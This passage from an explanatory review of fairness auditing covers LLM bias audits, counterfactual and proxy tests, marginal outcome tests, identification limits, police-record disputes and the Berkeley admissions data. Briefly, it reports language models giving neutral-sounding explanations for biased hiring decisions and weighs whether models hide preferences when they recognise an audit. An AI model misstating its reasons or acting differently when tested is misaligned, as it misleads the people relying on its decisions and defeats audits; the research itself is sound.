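Some of those differences may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same request, even with settings meant to prevent this. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which six clinical models changed their action in 2.5 to 23.7 percent of repeated runs. Random changes go in both directions, so they inflate the count of reversals without biasing the average gap. An auditor who wants to interpret individual reversals therefore has to measure how often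 the answer changes when the same application is resubmitted.

### Why audits of language models disagree

Audits have found that models favour minority applicants, penalise them, or treat them the same as other applicants, and the findings sometimes differ even for the same model. These differences are due partly to the model's age and partly to the details of the audit.

An audit's result can depend on how realistic the request is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple hiring prompts that warned against bias, and found almost no bias. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' explanations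 gave neutral-sounding grounds for the biased decisions.

An audit can also vary the form of the question. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 models 600 requests for financial help under names that signalled race and gender. The models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some minority groups when ranking requests side by side. When the models divided $10,000 among claimants, racial gaps averaged $36 if the requests differed only in the name and $121 if other differences between the requests disguised the test.

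Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 40,726 requests to five recent models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. The advantage for Black names in hiring ratings was 0.047 points on a five-point scale, about half of what Lukk had found. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 positions, which is at least comparable to any demographic effect in the rankings.

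In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models ranked candidates as tied whenever their applications differed only in race, but also whenever they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties on non-racial details cast doubt on a natural reading of the disguised tests, that models hide a racial preference when they recognise an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and they acknowledge that forcing a strict order, as earlier audits did, might produce different results.

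An audit's conclusion can depend on how it signals the user's race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and measured how much each signal shifted the answer to each question. The shifts for Black and white users correlated at 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, but the shifts for a single race correlated at only 0.66 across different types of signal. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users under some signals and disadvantage them under others.

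*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision-making models, warns that names vary in how they signal race, that they also signal social class, and that Hispanic names do not isolate race. Using many names helps separate the effect of a group from the effect of one unusual name, but it does not remove an association with class that all the names share.

Finally, studies differ in how small an effect they could detect. Young and Matthews asked models to assess patients in pain, stating race and sex in some cases and implying them by name in others. Their larger study tested 24 configurations of 17 models, and none of its 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. The evidence on pain ratings is strong, because they could exclude differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioid prescriptions is weaker, because their smaller study of four models could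 not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

Vohra and Ravikiran collected more data on hiring until they could rule out a ranking penalty larger than 0.052 positions, less than the largest penalty Lukk had reported (0.067, for Asian claimants). In lending and triage, they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 positions respectively, so a penalty of the size Lukk reported could still exist there. A null result in an audit is therefore informative only if readers know how large an effect it rules out, and only about the prompts, signals and models the audit covers.

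To study a subgroup, the auditor fixes some signals and varies others. For women over 60, the auditor would give every application an age over 60 and a woman's name, and change only the race that the name suggests. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of résumé summaries, uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and men and women of the same race share a surname. The comparison has to match the question, because comparing Black women with white women measures the effect of the racial signal among women, while comparing them with white men measures the combined effect of the race and gender signals.

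### Changing a model's inputs

An auditor who can query a model can change its inputs directly. The simplest test is to flip only the group label. If f(a, x) is the model's score for a person in group a with other characteristics x, the average effect for group 1 is

E[f(0, X) − f(1, X) | A = 1].

If the result is zero in every case, the model does not use the label directly, but indirect effects may remain, as they do under the group-blind lending rule.

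To catch such effects, an auditor can also neutralise proxies, which are inputs that carry information about group membership. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, sets protected attributes and their listed proxies to the values of an advantaged group, keeps the "merit" characteristics, and scores the person again:

shift(x) = s(x) − s(x*).

Here s is the model's score and x* is the altered record. A negative shift means the protected characteristics lowered the person's score. If the shift moves the score across the cut-off, the audit flags the decision. Averaging the shifts over a group shows how much the listed characteristics contribute to the group's scores.

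Barach tested the method on the COMPAS data and on US census records, where an income above $50,000 counted as the favourable decision. Neither dataset contains hiring decisions. In the census data, the average shift was +7.5 points for the advantaged group and −8.0 for the disadvantaged group. The positive shift is odd because people who already have the advantaged group's values should not change at all. The 15.5-point difference between the groups is easier to interpret because, with a linear score, it does not depend on the baseline.

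The size of the shift predicted which decisions would change much better than group membership did. Reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest shifts found 55 percent of the people who had missed a favourable decision because of their protected characteristics, while a review based on group membership found 6 percent. But the test counts a decision as affected only if neutralising the listed proxies changes it, so the result cannot show that the list is right. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap in selection rates but did not close it, because the merit characteristics (education, working hours and type of employer) also carried information about group membership.

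A wrong list can make the audit worthless. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, demonstrated this with simulated patients, for whom they knew the true source of each disparity. Their test replaces a disadvantaged group's proxy values with those of a reference group and computes the average size of the change in predicted risk:

average of |f(x̃) − f(x)| over the group,

where x̃ is the altered record. They subtracted the result for matched simulated patients with no added disparity, then compared it with a measure of errors in the recorded outcomes. With the correct list of proxies, the procedure classified all 144 cases correctly. They then gave it unrelated characteristics in 48 cases where the model did cause a disparity. It identified none of them, reported no material disparity in 36, and blamed errors in the outcome data in the other 12.

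These false negatives looked the same in the output as a clean result, so Roy and colleagues recommend choosing and justifying the list before the audit and publishing it with the findings. Even the successful version relied on a matched population without the disparity, which a real hospital would not have.

Text is especially hard to neutralise with a list. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* reports evidence that employers infer gender from a résumé's wording even without a name. When Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés given to language models and added membership of an alumni network, from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one, the membership alone could also bias the models' decisions.

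Karvonen and Marks addressed the problem inside the model by changing its activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent a text. They averaged the activations for texts about each group and took the difference as a "direction" for race or gender. While the model assessed a candidate, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups along that direction and left the rest unchanged. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. Although the race direction came from unrelated texts, adjusting the activations along it also reduced the effect of the colleges. This is indirect evidence that the models had been responding to race and not only to prestige. The method doesn't require a list of proxies, but it could miss information that the model encodes in some other way.

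An auditor applies an input test to a subgroup by averaging over its members' records, and the choice of baseline can hide unfairness. The earlier classifier, for example, approves only Black men and white women. If the auditor neutralises race and gender by making everyone a white man, a Black woman is still rejected, although changing only her race or only her gender would get her approved. An audit of intersections should therefore change each attribute separately as well as jointly.

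### Equalising a changeable factor

Auditors may also want to know what produces a disparity and what would reduce it. In 2018, the epidemiologists John Jackson and Tyler VanderWeele set out a way to study this without imagining a change in anyone's race. The analyst instead imagines giving a disadvantaged group another group's distribution of some changeable factor, such as income or school quality.

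Let M be the factor, and let G be a value drawn at random from group 0's distribution of M. Write D(M = G) for the decision a person would receive with that value. The original gap then splits into two parts:

reduction = P(D(M = G) = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 1)

remaining gap = P(D = 1 | A = 0) − P(D(M = G) = 1 | A = 1).

Both parts average over the actual members of group 1, and only the remaining gap also uses group 0's approval rate. Later outcomes, such as income or health, can replace D.

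In the lending example, suppose a public programme helps members of group 1 build credit records, so that their scores have the same distribution as group 0's. The bank keeps its cut-offs.

| Rule | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved now | Group 1 approved with group 0's scores | Original gap | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-risk | 50% | 10% | 25% | 40 | 25 |
| Group-blind | 37.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 15 | 0 |
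| Counterfactually fair | 30% | 30% | 45% | 0 | −15 |

The remaining gaps equal the direct effects calculated earlier, but finding them takes less information. The calculation needs only the distribution of scores in group 0, not the score that each member of group 1 would have had in group 0, so it would give the same answer even if membership of group 1 reversed the order of scores. It assumes that the bank would not change its cut-offs in response.

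If the gap does not shrink, equalising this factor would not reduce the disparity, although equalising other factors might. If no gap remains, equalising this factor would be enough to remove the disparity. The original gap can still be unfair, as with the group-blind rule, where unequal opportunities caused the gap.

Giving two groups the same resources can widen the gap between them if one group benefits more. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) imagine a subsidy for moving to a neighbourhood with good transport. Because of discrimination, the subsidy adds $100,000 to a minority recipient's income over ten years and $150,000 to a majority recipient's. If two people who would otherwise have earned the same both receive it, the majority recipient ends up earning $50,000 more over that period.

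A planner who has one subsidy to give and wants to maximise total income would choose the person from the majority. Kusner and colleagues propose limiting how much anyone may gain from an intervention because of their group. Under a limit of $40,000, the planner would give the subsidy to the person from the minority instead. They apply the idea to funding for advanced classes in New York City schools and allow for possible effects of one school's resources on other schools. However, their limit compares each person's outcome with what it would have been in the other group, so it relies on the hypothetical change of group that Jackson and VanderWeele's measure avoids.

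The analyst must also decide which characteristics to leave different between groups. Researchers on health disparities call these characteristics allowable, commonly including a patient's medical condition, and they are much like the admissible characteristics in justifiable fairness. Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, show how this choice changes a related calculation, which divides the variation in patients' care among their social group, medical condition and hospital. If group comes first, the share attributed to it includes differences in care that arise because some groups are sicker, but if medical condition comes first, that share includes only differences among patients with the same condition.

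In the lending example, with groups of equal size, group membership accounts for about 2.7 percent of the variation in the group-blind rule's decisions if it comes first, and none of it if the credit score comes first. These percentages have no sign, so they cannot show which group is worse off.

For a subgroup, the analyst draws the new values from a matching part of the other group. For example, the analyst might give Black women over 60 the income distribution of white women over 60, which addresses the racial gap among older women. Using the distribution of white men over 60 instead would address race and gender together. The two analyses can recommend different policies, so an auditor has to name the reference group.

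### Shifting a group's approval rate

A lender can slightly raise its approval rate for a randomly chosen part of each group and then follow the people who get loans as a result. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) describes this as the ideal experiment for a marginal outcome test.

The auditor divides each group at random into two halves and asks the lender to approve a few more applicants in one of them. For group a, the result is

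[E(Y | higher rate, A = a) − E(Y | usual rate, A = a)] / [P(D = 1 | higher rate, A = a) − P(D = 1 | usual rate, A = a)].

The numerator is the change in average outcomes, and the denominator is the change in the approval rate. In lending, we can set Y to 1 for a repaid loan and to 0 for a default or no loan, so the ratio is the share of the extra loans that borrowers repay. As the change in the approval rate shrinks, the ratio approaches the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among applicants the lender is indifferent about approving. Hull compares this average between groups, but uses a bad outcome, such as a crime committed by a defendant awaiting trial, instead of repayment.

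Suppose the bank lowers the group-blind cut-off from 625 to 615 for half of the applicants in each group. It then makes 50 extra loans for every 1,000 of these applicants in each group. Borrowers repay 37 of the 50 in group 0 and 32 of the 50 in group 1, or 74 and 64 percent. At a score of exactly 625, the rates are 75 and 65 percent. A larger change would measure the margin less accurately. With a cut-off of 575, only 70 percent of the extra borrowers in group 0 would repay.

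The auditor randomises which applicants face the lower bar, but the lender must still choose the next-best applicants in its own ranking. If it instead picked refused applicants from group 0 at random, the audit would measure the average repayment rate among all refused applicants in that group, 62.5 percent, rather than the rate at the margin.

This experiment is easier with an automated rule, because the auditor can list the applicants who score between 615 and 625 and follow them. With a human loan officer, nobody knows which approved applicants would otherwise have been refused, so the auditor can only compare the two halves. With 1,000 applicants from group 0 in each half, the estimated repayment rate of 74 percent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 12 percentage points for the rule and about 43 for the loan officer. Such experiments are rarely feasible, and most applied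 studies look for similar variation that arose without an experiment.

Equal results in two groups mean that slightly expanding approvals would produce equally good outcomes in both. The groups' access to loans can still differ. Under the equal-risk rule, for example, the groups have equal results at the cut-off but very unequal approval rates.

To test a subgroup, the auditor has to vary the approval rate within it. Suppose the lender is strict with older applicants in group 1, whose marginal borrowers repay 80 percent of the time, and lenient with younger ones, whose marginal borrowers repay 60 percent of the time. If equal numbers of each receive loans when the approval rate rises, their average repayment rate is 70 percent, which could match group 0's. Separate experiments for older and younger applicants would reveal the difference, but each would need roughly as many people as the original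 experiment to be equally precise.

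## Whether observational data can settle the question

A causal quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If two causal models satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data but give different values for the quantity, it is unidentified, and a larger sample does not help because both models would fit it equally well.

Two models adapted from *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* show how this can happen. In both, a university has two departments, each of which admits half of the men and half of the women who apply, and the admissions committee tosses a coin for each applicant. In the first model, the committee admits applicants on heads. In the second, Department 1 admits men on heads and women on tails, while Department 2 does the reverse.

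| | Coin only | Coin and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Admission rate for each sex in each department | 50% | 50% |
| Admission rate if we set everyone's sex and department | 50% | 50% |
| Applicants whose result would change with their sex (same department, same toss) | 0% | 100% |

The first two rows match, so neither the admissions records nor a perfect experiment could show which model is true. Telling them apart would require seeing the coins. Observational data alone may not determine the second row either.

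### What each definition requires

Effects on average approval rates are the easiest to identify. If Z stands for the common causes of group membership and the decision, then

P(D = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ P(D = 1 | A = a, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over z.

The earlier calculation for teachers uses this formula, with the neighbourhood as Z. The analyst must have recorded every common cause, and must know enough of the causal diagram to avoid mistaking a consequence of group membership for a common cause. The data must also include members of both groups at every value of Z, a condition called overlap.

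Direct effects need a further assumption, that nothing unrecorded affects both the intermediate characteristic and the decision. At Berkeley, let M be the department, with A = 0 for men and A = 1 for women. Men's direct advantage is then

The difference between groups A = 0 and A = 1 in the probability that D = 1, taken at each value of M and averaged over the distribution of M in group A = 1, is Σₘ [P(D = 1 | A = 0, M = m) − P(D = 1 | A = 1, M = m)] × P(M = m | A = 1).

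The formula compares men's and women's admission rates within each department and weights the differences by where women applied. The most widely used version of the data covers 4,526 applicants to the six largest departments. Men's overall admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's, but the formula gives a direct effect of about 0.1 points in women's favour. The difference varies by department, and one admitted 82 percent of female applicants and 62 percent of male applicants.

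The statistician William Kruskal objected to this kind of comparison in the 1970s, in an exchange with Peter Bickel, who had led the original study. An unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. If a department preferred state residents, and the women who applied to it were more often residents than the men, equal admission rates could conceal discrimination against women.

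Individual counterfactuals require the equations or an assumption strong enough to replace them. Rank matching, for example, assumes that group membership never changes the order of people's scores, and the bank's records are not enough to confirm this.

### Unrecorded causes and missing people

Most causal models of fairness assume that group membership is unconfounded, which is hard to believe for race. Fawkes and colleagues point out that a child's race is correlated from birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood, all of which affect later outcomes. An analyst could treat these as part of what race is or as separate causes to adjust for, and the two choices lead to different counterfactuals. Adding the parents' race to the model doesn't solve the problem, because the same problem arises for the parents.

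Fawkes and colleagues therefore restrict their formal argument to sex at birth, where the assumption is more believable. As with the law school applicants, it can still fail once a dataset leaves some people out. Let R = 1 if a person is in the data. They prove that a standard model can reproduce the true counterfactuals only if

P(R(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = a′).

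A person's chance of entering the data, relative to the average for their group, must be the same as it would have been if they had belonged to the other group. This condition holds for a census or a random sample. Otherwise, it generally holds only if the effects of selection cancel exactly, which there is seldom reason to expect.

Sometimes the data can show that the condition fails. The Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting income, comes from the 1994 US census and includes only people who meet certain rules, such as having worked a positive number of hours. Women were included at slightly less than half the rate of men. If the condition held, a woman's chance of inclusion would be slightly less than half her chance had she been a man. But a woman who meets the rules is certain to be included, so her chance as a man would have to be over 200 percent, which is impossible. Therefore,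 no standard model can give the right counterfactuals for this dataset. Fawkes and colleagues note that two earlier studies of path-specific fairness used it, so those studies lacked the conditions that guarantee identification.

The check is harder to apply to the law school data because people do not become applicants by a fixed rule. It would require a profile for which more than 75 percent of the women applied. Finding no such profile would not show that selection was harmless.

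Two possible reinterpretations of the standard counterfactuals both have problems. The counterfactuals could describe only people who would have applied to law school as either sex, but nobody can tell who those people are. They could instead describe a change of sex at the moment of application, but then the model should not change an applicant's grades and test scores, which are already settled. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that a predictor built on such a model often guarantees only equal decision rates among the people in the data.

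This conclusion is a theorem, given the premises. Anyone defending the standard models has to either argue that selection into a particular dataset was harmless or model the selection, which usually takes more data or assumptions.

### The dispute over police records

Police records are an especially troublesome selected sample because the officers whose conduct is in question also decide who enters the data. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that studies of stop records therefore understate racial bias in the use of force. They define the effect of race for each encounter in terms of what the officer would have done if a civilian of another race had been in the same place at the same time, behaving in the same way.

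In a hypothetical city, officers see 200 incidents involving minority civilians and 200 involving white civilians, half of them serious and half minor. They stop everyone involved in a serious incident. In minor incidents, they stop every minority civilian but only one white civilian in five.

| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents: stops | 100 | 100 |
| Serious incidents: uses of force | 40 | 40 |
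| Minor incidents: stops | 100 | 20 |
| Minor incidents: uses of force | 10 | 2 |
| Uses of force per stop | 25% | 35% |

Officers stopped 200 minority civilians and used force against 50 of them. If those civilians had been white, officers would have stopped 120 of them and used force against 42. Race therefore accounts for eight uses of force, or 4 percentage points per minority stop. Yet the records seem to show bias against white people, because the recorded rate of force per stop is 10 points higher for white civilians.

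Adjusting for the seriousness of the incident does not recover the 4 points. Force follows 40 percent of serious stops and 10 percent of minor stops in both groups, so the adjusted gap is zero. Knox and colleagues quote the economist Roland Fryer as writing that regression can recover the effect of race if race is as good as randomly assigned, given the control variables. The invented city meets this condition, but the regression still does not recover the effect. If "the effect of race" includes its effect on who gets stopped, this part of the dispute is mathematical, and Knox and colleagues are right.

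They also derive a correction. Let ρ be the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. Then

effect per minority stop = recorded gap + ρ × rate of force in white stops.

In the invented city, ρ is 80/200, or 0.4, and the formula gives −10 + 0.4 × 35 = 4 points.

The correction rests on four assumptions:

- Every use of force appears in the records.
- Officers never stop a white civilian whom they would have let pass as a member of a minority.
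- Force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in those where they stop only minority civilians.
- Race is as good as random, given the recorded circumstances of the encounter.

Knox and colleagues defend the first three as plausible. They call the fourth strong and adopt it mainly to show that the problem remains even if it holds.

In data on about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York City between 2003 and 2013, an analysis that ignored bias in whom officers stopped implied that they had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of their race. Correcting for this bias raised the estimate to about 56,000. It also raised the estimated share of all uses of force against these groups that was discriminatory from 10 to 39 percent.

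These figures depend heavily on ρ. The records are consistent with any value from zero to just below one, so Knox and colleagues had to estimate it separately. The article gave ρ as 0.32 for Black civilians and 0.35 for Hispanic civilians. A *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error caused the published table to use 0.35 for both, and that correcting it changes the estimates only slightly. An earlier *Erratum* (2020) corrected the description of another result, the number of Hispanic civilians per 1,000 encounters whom officers pushed against a wall because of their race. The conventional analysis implied 2.4, and the revised estimate was at least 22, not 26 as the article had stated.

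Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that selected records can still answer a narrower question. Their main example is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people whom the police have arrested. The arrests may have been discriminatory, but they happened before the prosecutor read the file. One can therefore ask how the prosecutor's decisions would change if the files of these same people indicated another race. With C = 1 for a charge and Z now standing for race as the prosecutor perceives it, this second-stage effect is

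E[C(Black) − C(white) | R = 1],

where R = 1 means that the police made an arrest.

To identify it, Gaebler and colleagues assume what they call subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, perceived race must be independent of the decisions that the prosecutor would make under each perception:

C(z) independent of Z, given X and R = 1.

An ordinary benchmark test identifies the effect of race on the prosecutor's decision if the analyst has recorded everything else that affects the decision and there is overlap. The test must average the adjusted gaps over everyone arrested. The analyst does not need to know why the police made the arrests.

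Gaebler and colleagues tested this in simulations where officers discriminated in both their arrests and their written reports. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true second-stage effect 94 to 96 percent of the time when the analysis included the report that the prosecutor had read, but only 1 to 30 percent of the time when it didn't. Without the report, the estimates were too low.

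They then examined felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51 percent of the Black people arrested and 50 percent of the white people. After adjustment for criminal history, alleged offences and other details, the estimated effect of being Black on the chance of a charge was −0.8 percentage points (confidence interval −1.8 to 0.2), and the estimated effect of being male was 2.5 points (1.4 to 3.7). These results suggest little discrimination by the prosecutors, if the analysis accounted for the information they relied on. The results do not rule out discrimination elsewhere in the county's justice system, because the analysis would treat a biased arrest or a falsified report as a fact of the case.

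The two papers' theorems are compatible. In the invented city, the effect that includes the stop is 4 points, while the second-stage effect is zero because officers treat all stopped civilians alike. Which effect matters depends on the purpose. A civilian who would not have been stopped if white has little reason to care that the officer then used force even-handedly. But a court judging a prosecutor may need to separate the prosecutor's conduct from that of the police.

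Even an effect that includes the stop must be measured from some starting point. Gaebler and colleagues note that officers may be patrolling a neighbourhood because of its racial composition, so starting when an officer sees a civilian can also leave out discrimination.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the assumptions are credible. Knox and colleagues reject the assumption needed to estimate the second-stage effect for police force, because an officer's sense of threat can affect both the stop and the use of force, and no record captures it reliably. Gaebler and colleagues concede that the use of force by a single officer is a hard case. Their approach is much more convincing when the decision-maker is a prosecutor working from a file that researchers can also read.

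Knox and colleagues show that, under their four assumptions, it would also be enough to know how many encounters officers had with each group, including those that led to no stop. They suggest estimating this from traffic or body-worn cameras. In the invented city, officers stop every minority person they encounter and use force in 25 percent of those stops. They stop 60 percent of the white people they encounter and use force in 35 percent of those stops. The effect of race per encounter is 0.25 × 1 − 0.35 × 0.6, or 4 percentage points, and calculating it doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ.

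### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When the data do not determine a quantity, they may still limit it to a range. Suppose an auditor in the lending example knows that group membership is unconfounded, but not how it affects anyone's credit score. The share of people whose decision would change with their group must then be at least the difference between the two groups' approval rates and, in this example, at most their sum.

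| Rule | Approval rates | Share whose decision would change | True share in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-risk | 50% and 10% | 40% to 60% | 40% |
| Group-blind | 37.5% and 22.5% | 15% to 60% | 15% |
| Counterfactually fair | 30% and 30% | 0% to 60% | 0% |

The lower limits apply if group membership leaves the order of scores unchanged, and the upper limits apply if it reverses the order. The auditor can conclude that the first two rules are not counterfactually fair. The third rule might be counterfactually fair, or it might treat 60 percent of people differently because of their group.

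Real cases have more variables and usually some hidden confounding, so the limits are harder to derive. Yongkai Wu, Lu Zhang and Xintao Wu published a method of bounding counterfactual fairness in 2019. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, offer a more general one for any data with a finite number of categories. It does not assume that effects are linear, and it works in three stages:

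1. A causal discovery algorithm uses patterns of independence in the data to find a set of possible causal diagrams.
2. The researchers remove diagrams that conflict with background knowledge. For example, a criminal charge cannot affect a person's age.
3. For each remaining diagram, a sampling program draws many complete models that fit the data and calculates the effect in each. The middle 95 percent of the results form the reported interval.

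The method therefore works even if the diagram is only partly known. If several diagrams remain after the second stage, the method pools their results, which usually widens the interval. The third stage is feasible because hidden variables with a limited number of values can represent every possibility, as Rho and colleagues prove. With four two-valued variables, for example, each hidden variable needs at most 17 values.

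They applied the method to COMPAS, counting scores above 5 out of 10 as high. African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high score. The estimated spurious effect of race was between 23.5 and 27.7 points, and the direct and indirect effects were exactly zero.

Those zeros come from the diagram. After the first two stages, one diagram remained for each protected attribute, and the one for race had no causal path from race to the score, either directly or through the defendant's criminal record. On this diagram, COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Someone who thinks that biased policing adds to Black defendants' records would include a path through the criminal record, as Rho and colleagues do in their introductory illustration, and could reach a different conclusion. Rho and colleagues still regard the spurious effect as evidence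 of unfairness, because a score might use or infer something like a defendant's postcode.

For age and sex, the intervals are too wide to settle much. Rho and colleagues report that being over 30 has a negative direct effect on the chance of a high score, but the interval runs from −23.5 to +0.1 points. When they average the direct effect over all defendants, the interval runs from −0.4 to +9.8 points, so even the effect's direction is uncertain. The interval for the indirect effect of being male runs from −5.8 to +17.4 points.

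These limits also cover only the middle 95 percent of the sampled models, not the worst case. The sampling program starts from prior probabilities for the possible models, and where the data cannot distinguish between models, the priors still influence which ones fall in that middle 95 percent. An auditor who wants the full range can report the smallest and largest sampled values, as Rho and colleagues suggest, though getting close to the true limits takes many samples.

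Sensitivity analysis measures how badly an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. In the invented city, the effect of race on force per minority stop is −10 + 35ρ points, where ρ is the share of minority stops that officers would not have made had the civilians been white. The effect is positive if ρ is more than about 29 percent. Readers who disagree about ρ will still agree on the sign of the effect if their values fall on the same side of that threshold.

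In a simple linear model, the error from an unrecorded confounder is its effect on the decision multiplied by the difference in how common it is in the two groups, after adjustment for the recorded characteristics. For example, an unrecorded type of evidence could account for all of the 2.5-point effect of being male on felony charges if it raised the chance of a charge by 25 percentage points and was 10 percentage points more common in men's cases. Judging whether such evidence exists requires knowledge of how the prosecutor's office works.

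### What the Berkeley records can rule out

Observational data can sometimes refute a claim of fairness even when hidden confounding is possible. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* develops such tests for the claim that sex had no direct effect on admission to any department.

The simplest case is Bickel's, in which nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of department and admission. If sex has no direct effect on admission, men and women who apply to the same department must have the same chance of admission. A difference too large to be due to chance refutes the claim of no direct effect. Equal rates do not prove it, because sex can affect individual decisions without changing the rates, as in the model where the committee uses both a coin and the applicant's sex.

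Suppose instead that hidden factors may affect both department choice and admission, as Kruskal suggested, but that sex itself is still unconfounded. Admission rates within a department may then differ without any direct effect. There is still a limit on how extreme the figures can be. For each department m,

P(M = m, D = 1 | A = 0) + P(M = m, D = 0 | A = 1) ≤ 1,

and the same must hold with the sexes exchanged. These are called instrumental-variable inequalities.

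To see why they hold, consider two groups: people who would apply to department m and be admitted if they were men, and people who would apply there and be rejected if they were women. If sex has no direct effect, the department would make the same decision about a given person either way, so nobody can belong to both groups. The two groups' shares of the population therefore cannot add up to more than 100 percent.

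At Berkeley, the largest of these sums is for Department C. Of the 2,691 men in the data, 120 (4.5 percent) applied there and were admitted. Of the 1,835 women, 391 (21.3 percent) applied there and were rejected. The sum is about 26 percent, far below the limit. A version of the test that allows for chance variation found no violation in a million simulated draws. The paper concludes that the fairness of Berkeley's admissions is undecidable from these data.

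That verdict is right, but no set of admissions decisions could have failed the test. Only 12 percent of men and 32 percent of women applied to Department C. If it had admitted every man who applied and rejected every woman, the sum would still have been only 44 percent, and the corresponding figures for the other departments are lower.

The test is useful only when large shares of both groups are in the same category. Suppose that 90 percent of each sex applied to one department, which admitted 80 percent of its male applicants and 20 percent of its female applicants. Then 72 percent of all men applied there and were admitted, and 72 percent of all women applied there and were rejected. These shares add up to 144 percent, so no hidden factor affecting department choice and admission could explain the figures without a direct effect of sex.

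The same records also limit the size of the direct effect. If everyone had to apply to Department C, being a woman could change the admission rate by anywhere from −81 to +74 percentage points. Assuming no hidden confounding narrows this range to an estimate of about −3 points.

A second dataset shows that the assumption can also change the conclusion. It covers 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university, which awarded *cum laude* to 6.57 percent of men and 3.68 percent of women. The gap remains within academic fields, so the data indicate unfairness if no hidden factor affects both a student's field and the award. If such factors are possible, the data satisfy the inequalities and the question is again undecidable.

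*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* also proves that three versions of the claim have the same observable consequences: that the causal diagram has no arrow from sex to admission, that sex has no average effect when the department is set, and that no individual's result would change. Under the paper's assumptions, records of sex, department and admission therefore cannot distinguish between them, even though they differ in meaning.

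### When an observable criterion is enough

In some settings, a causal assumption makes counterfactual fairness equivalent to a criterion an auditor can check directly. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, identify three such settings, which differ in how group membership became associated with the recorded outcome.

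| Source of the association | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the recorded outcome | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution, but race does not affect who commits them | Equal decision rates |
| Selection on the outcome | Both having a disease and being wealthier make people more likely to get the lab tests that put them in the data | Equal error rates |
| Selection on the predictors | A bank has data only on its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and group | Calibration |

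Calibration and equal error rates generally conflict, as the COMPAS debate showed. On this account, the choice between them depends partly on how the data arose. An auditor who can establish how the data arose would not need to estimate anyone's counterfactual.

Anthis and Veitch also question whether counterfactual fairness must reduce accuracy. It did in the law school study by Kusner and colleagues, who measured accuracy on the same kind of data they had used to build their models. If those data are biased, the relevant measure is accuracy in a population without the bias. Anthis and Veitch prove that, under certain forms of selection, the counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate one in such a population.

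The equivalences depend on strong conditions. Group membership must share no causes with the other variables, which Fawkes and colleagues doubt is true for race. The association between group membership and the outcome must also be "purely spurious", meaning that changing someone's group would not change their true outcome. The lending example violates this condition, because membership of group 1 itself lowers the chance of repayment. The third condition, faithfulness, requires that causal effects do not cancel exactly.

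Anthis and Veitch connect equal decision rates to counterfactual fairness, while Silva gives counterexamples. Both results are mathematically sound, but Anthis and Veitch assume faithfulness, which rules out Silva's examples. In those examples, group membership changes individuals' characteristics but happens to leave the overall distribution the same.

Exact cancellation may be rare in nature, but it is less surprising in a designed system. Fawkes and colleagues mention policy decisions, where one effect may exist in order to offset another. Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing tools for enforcing group criteria to achieve counterfactual fairness. But a developer who adjusts a model until its approval rates match may be creating the cancellation that faithfulness rules out. The equivalence is therefore more credible for a model that meets the criterion without being tuned to.

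## Marginal outcome tests: comparing people at the edge of approval

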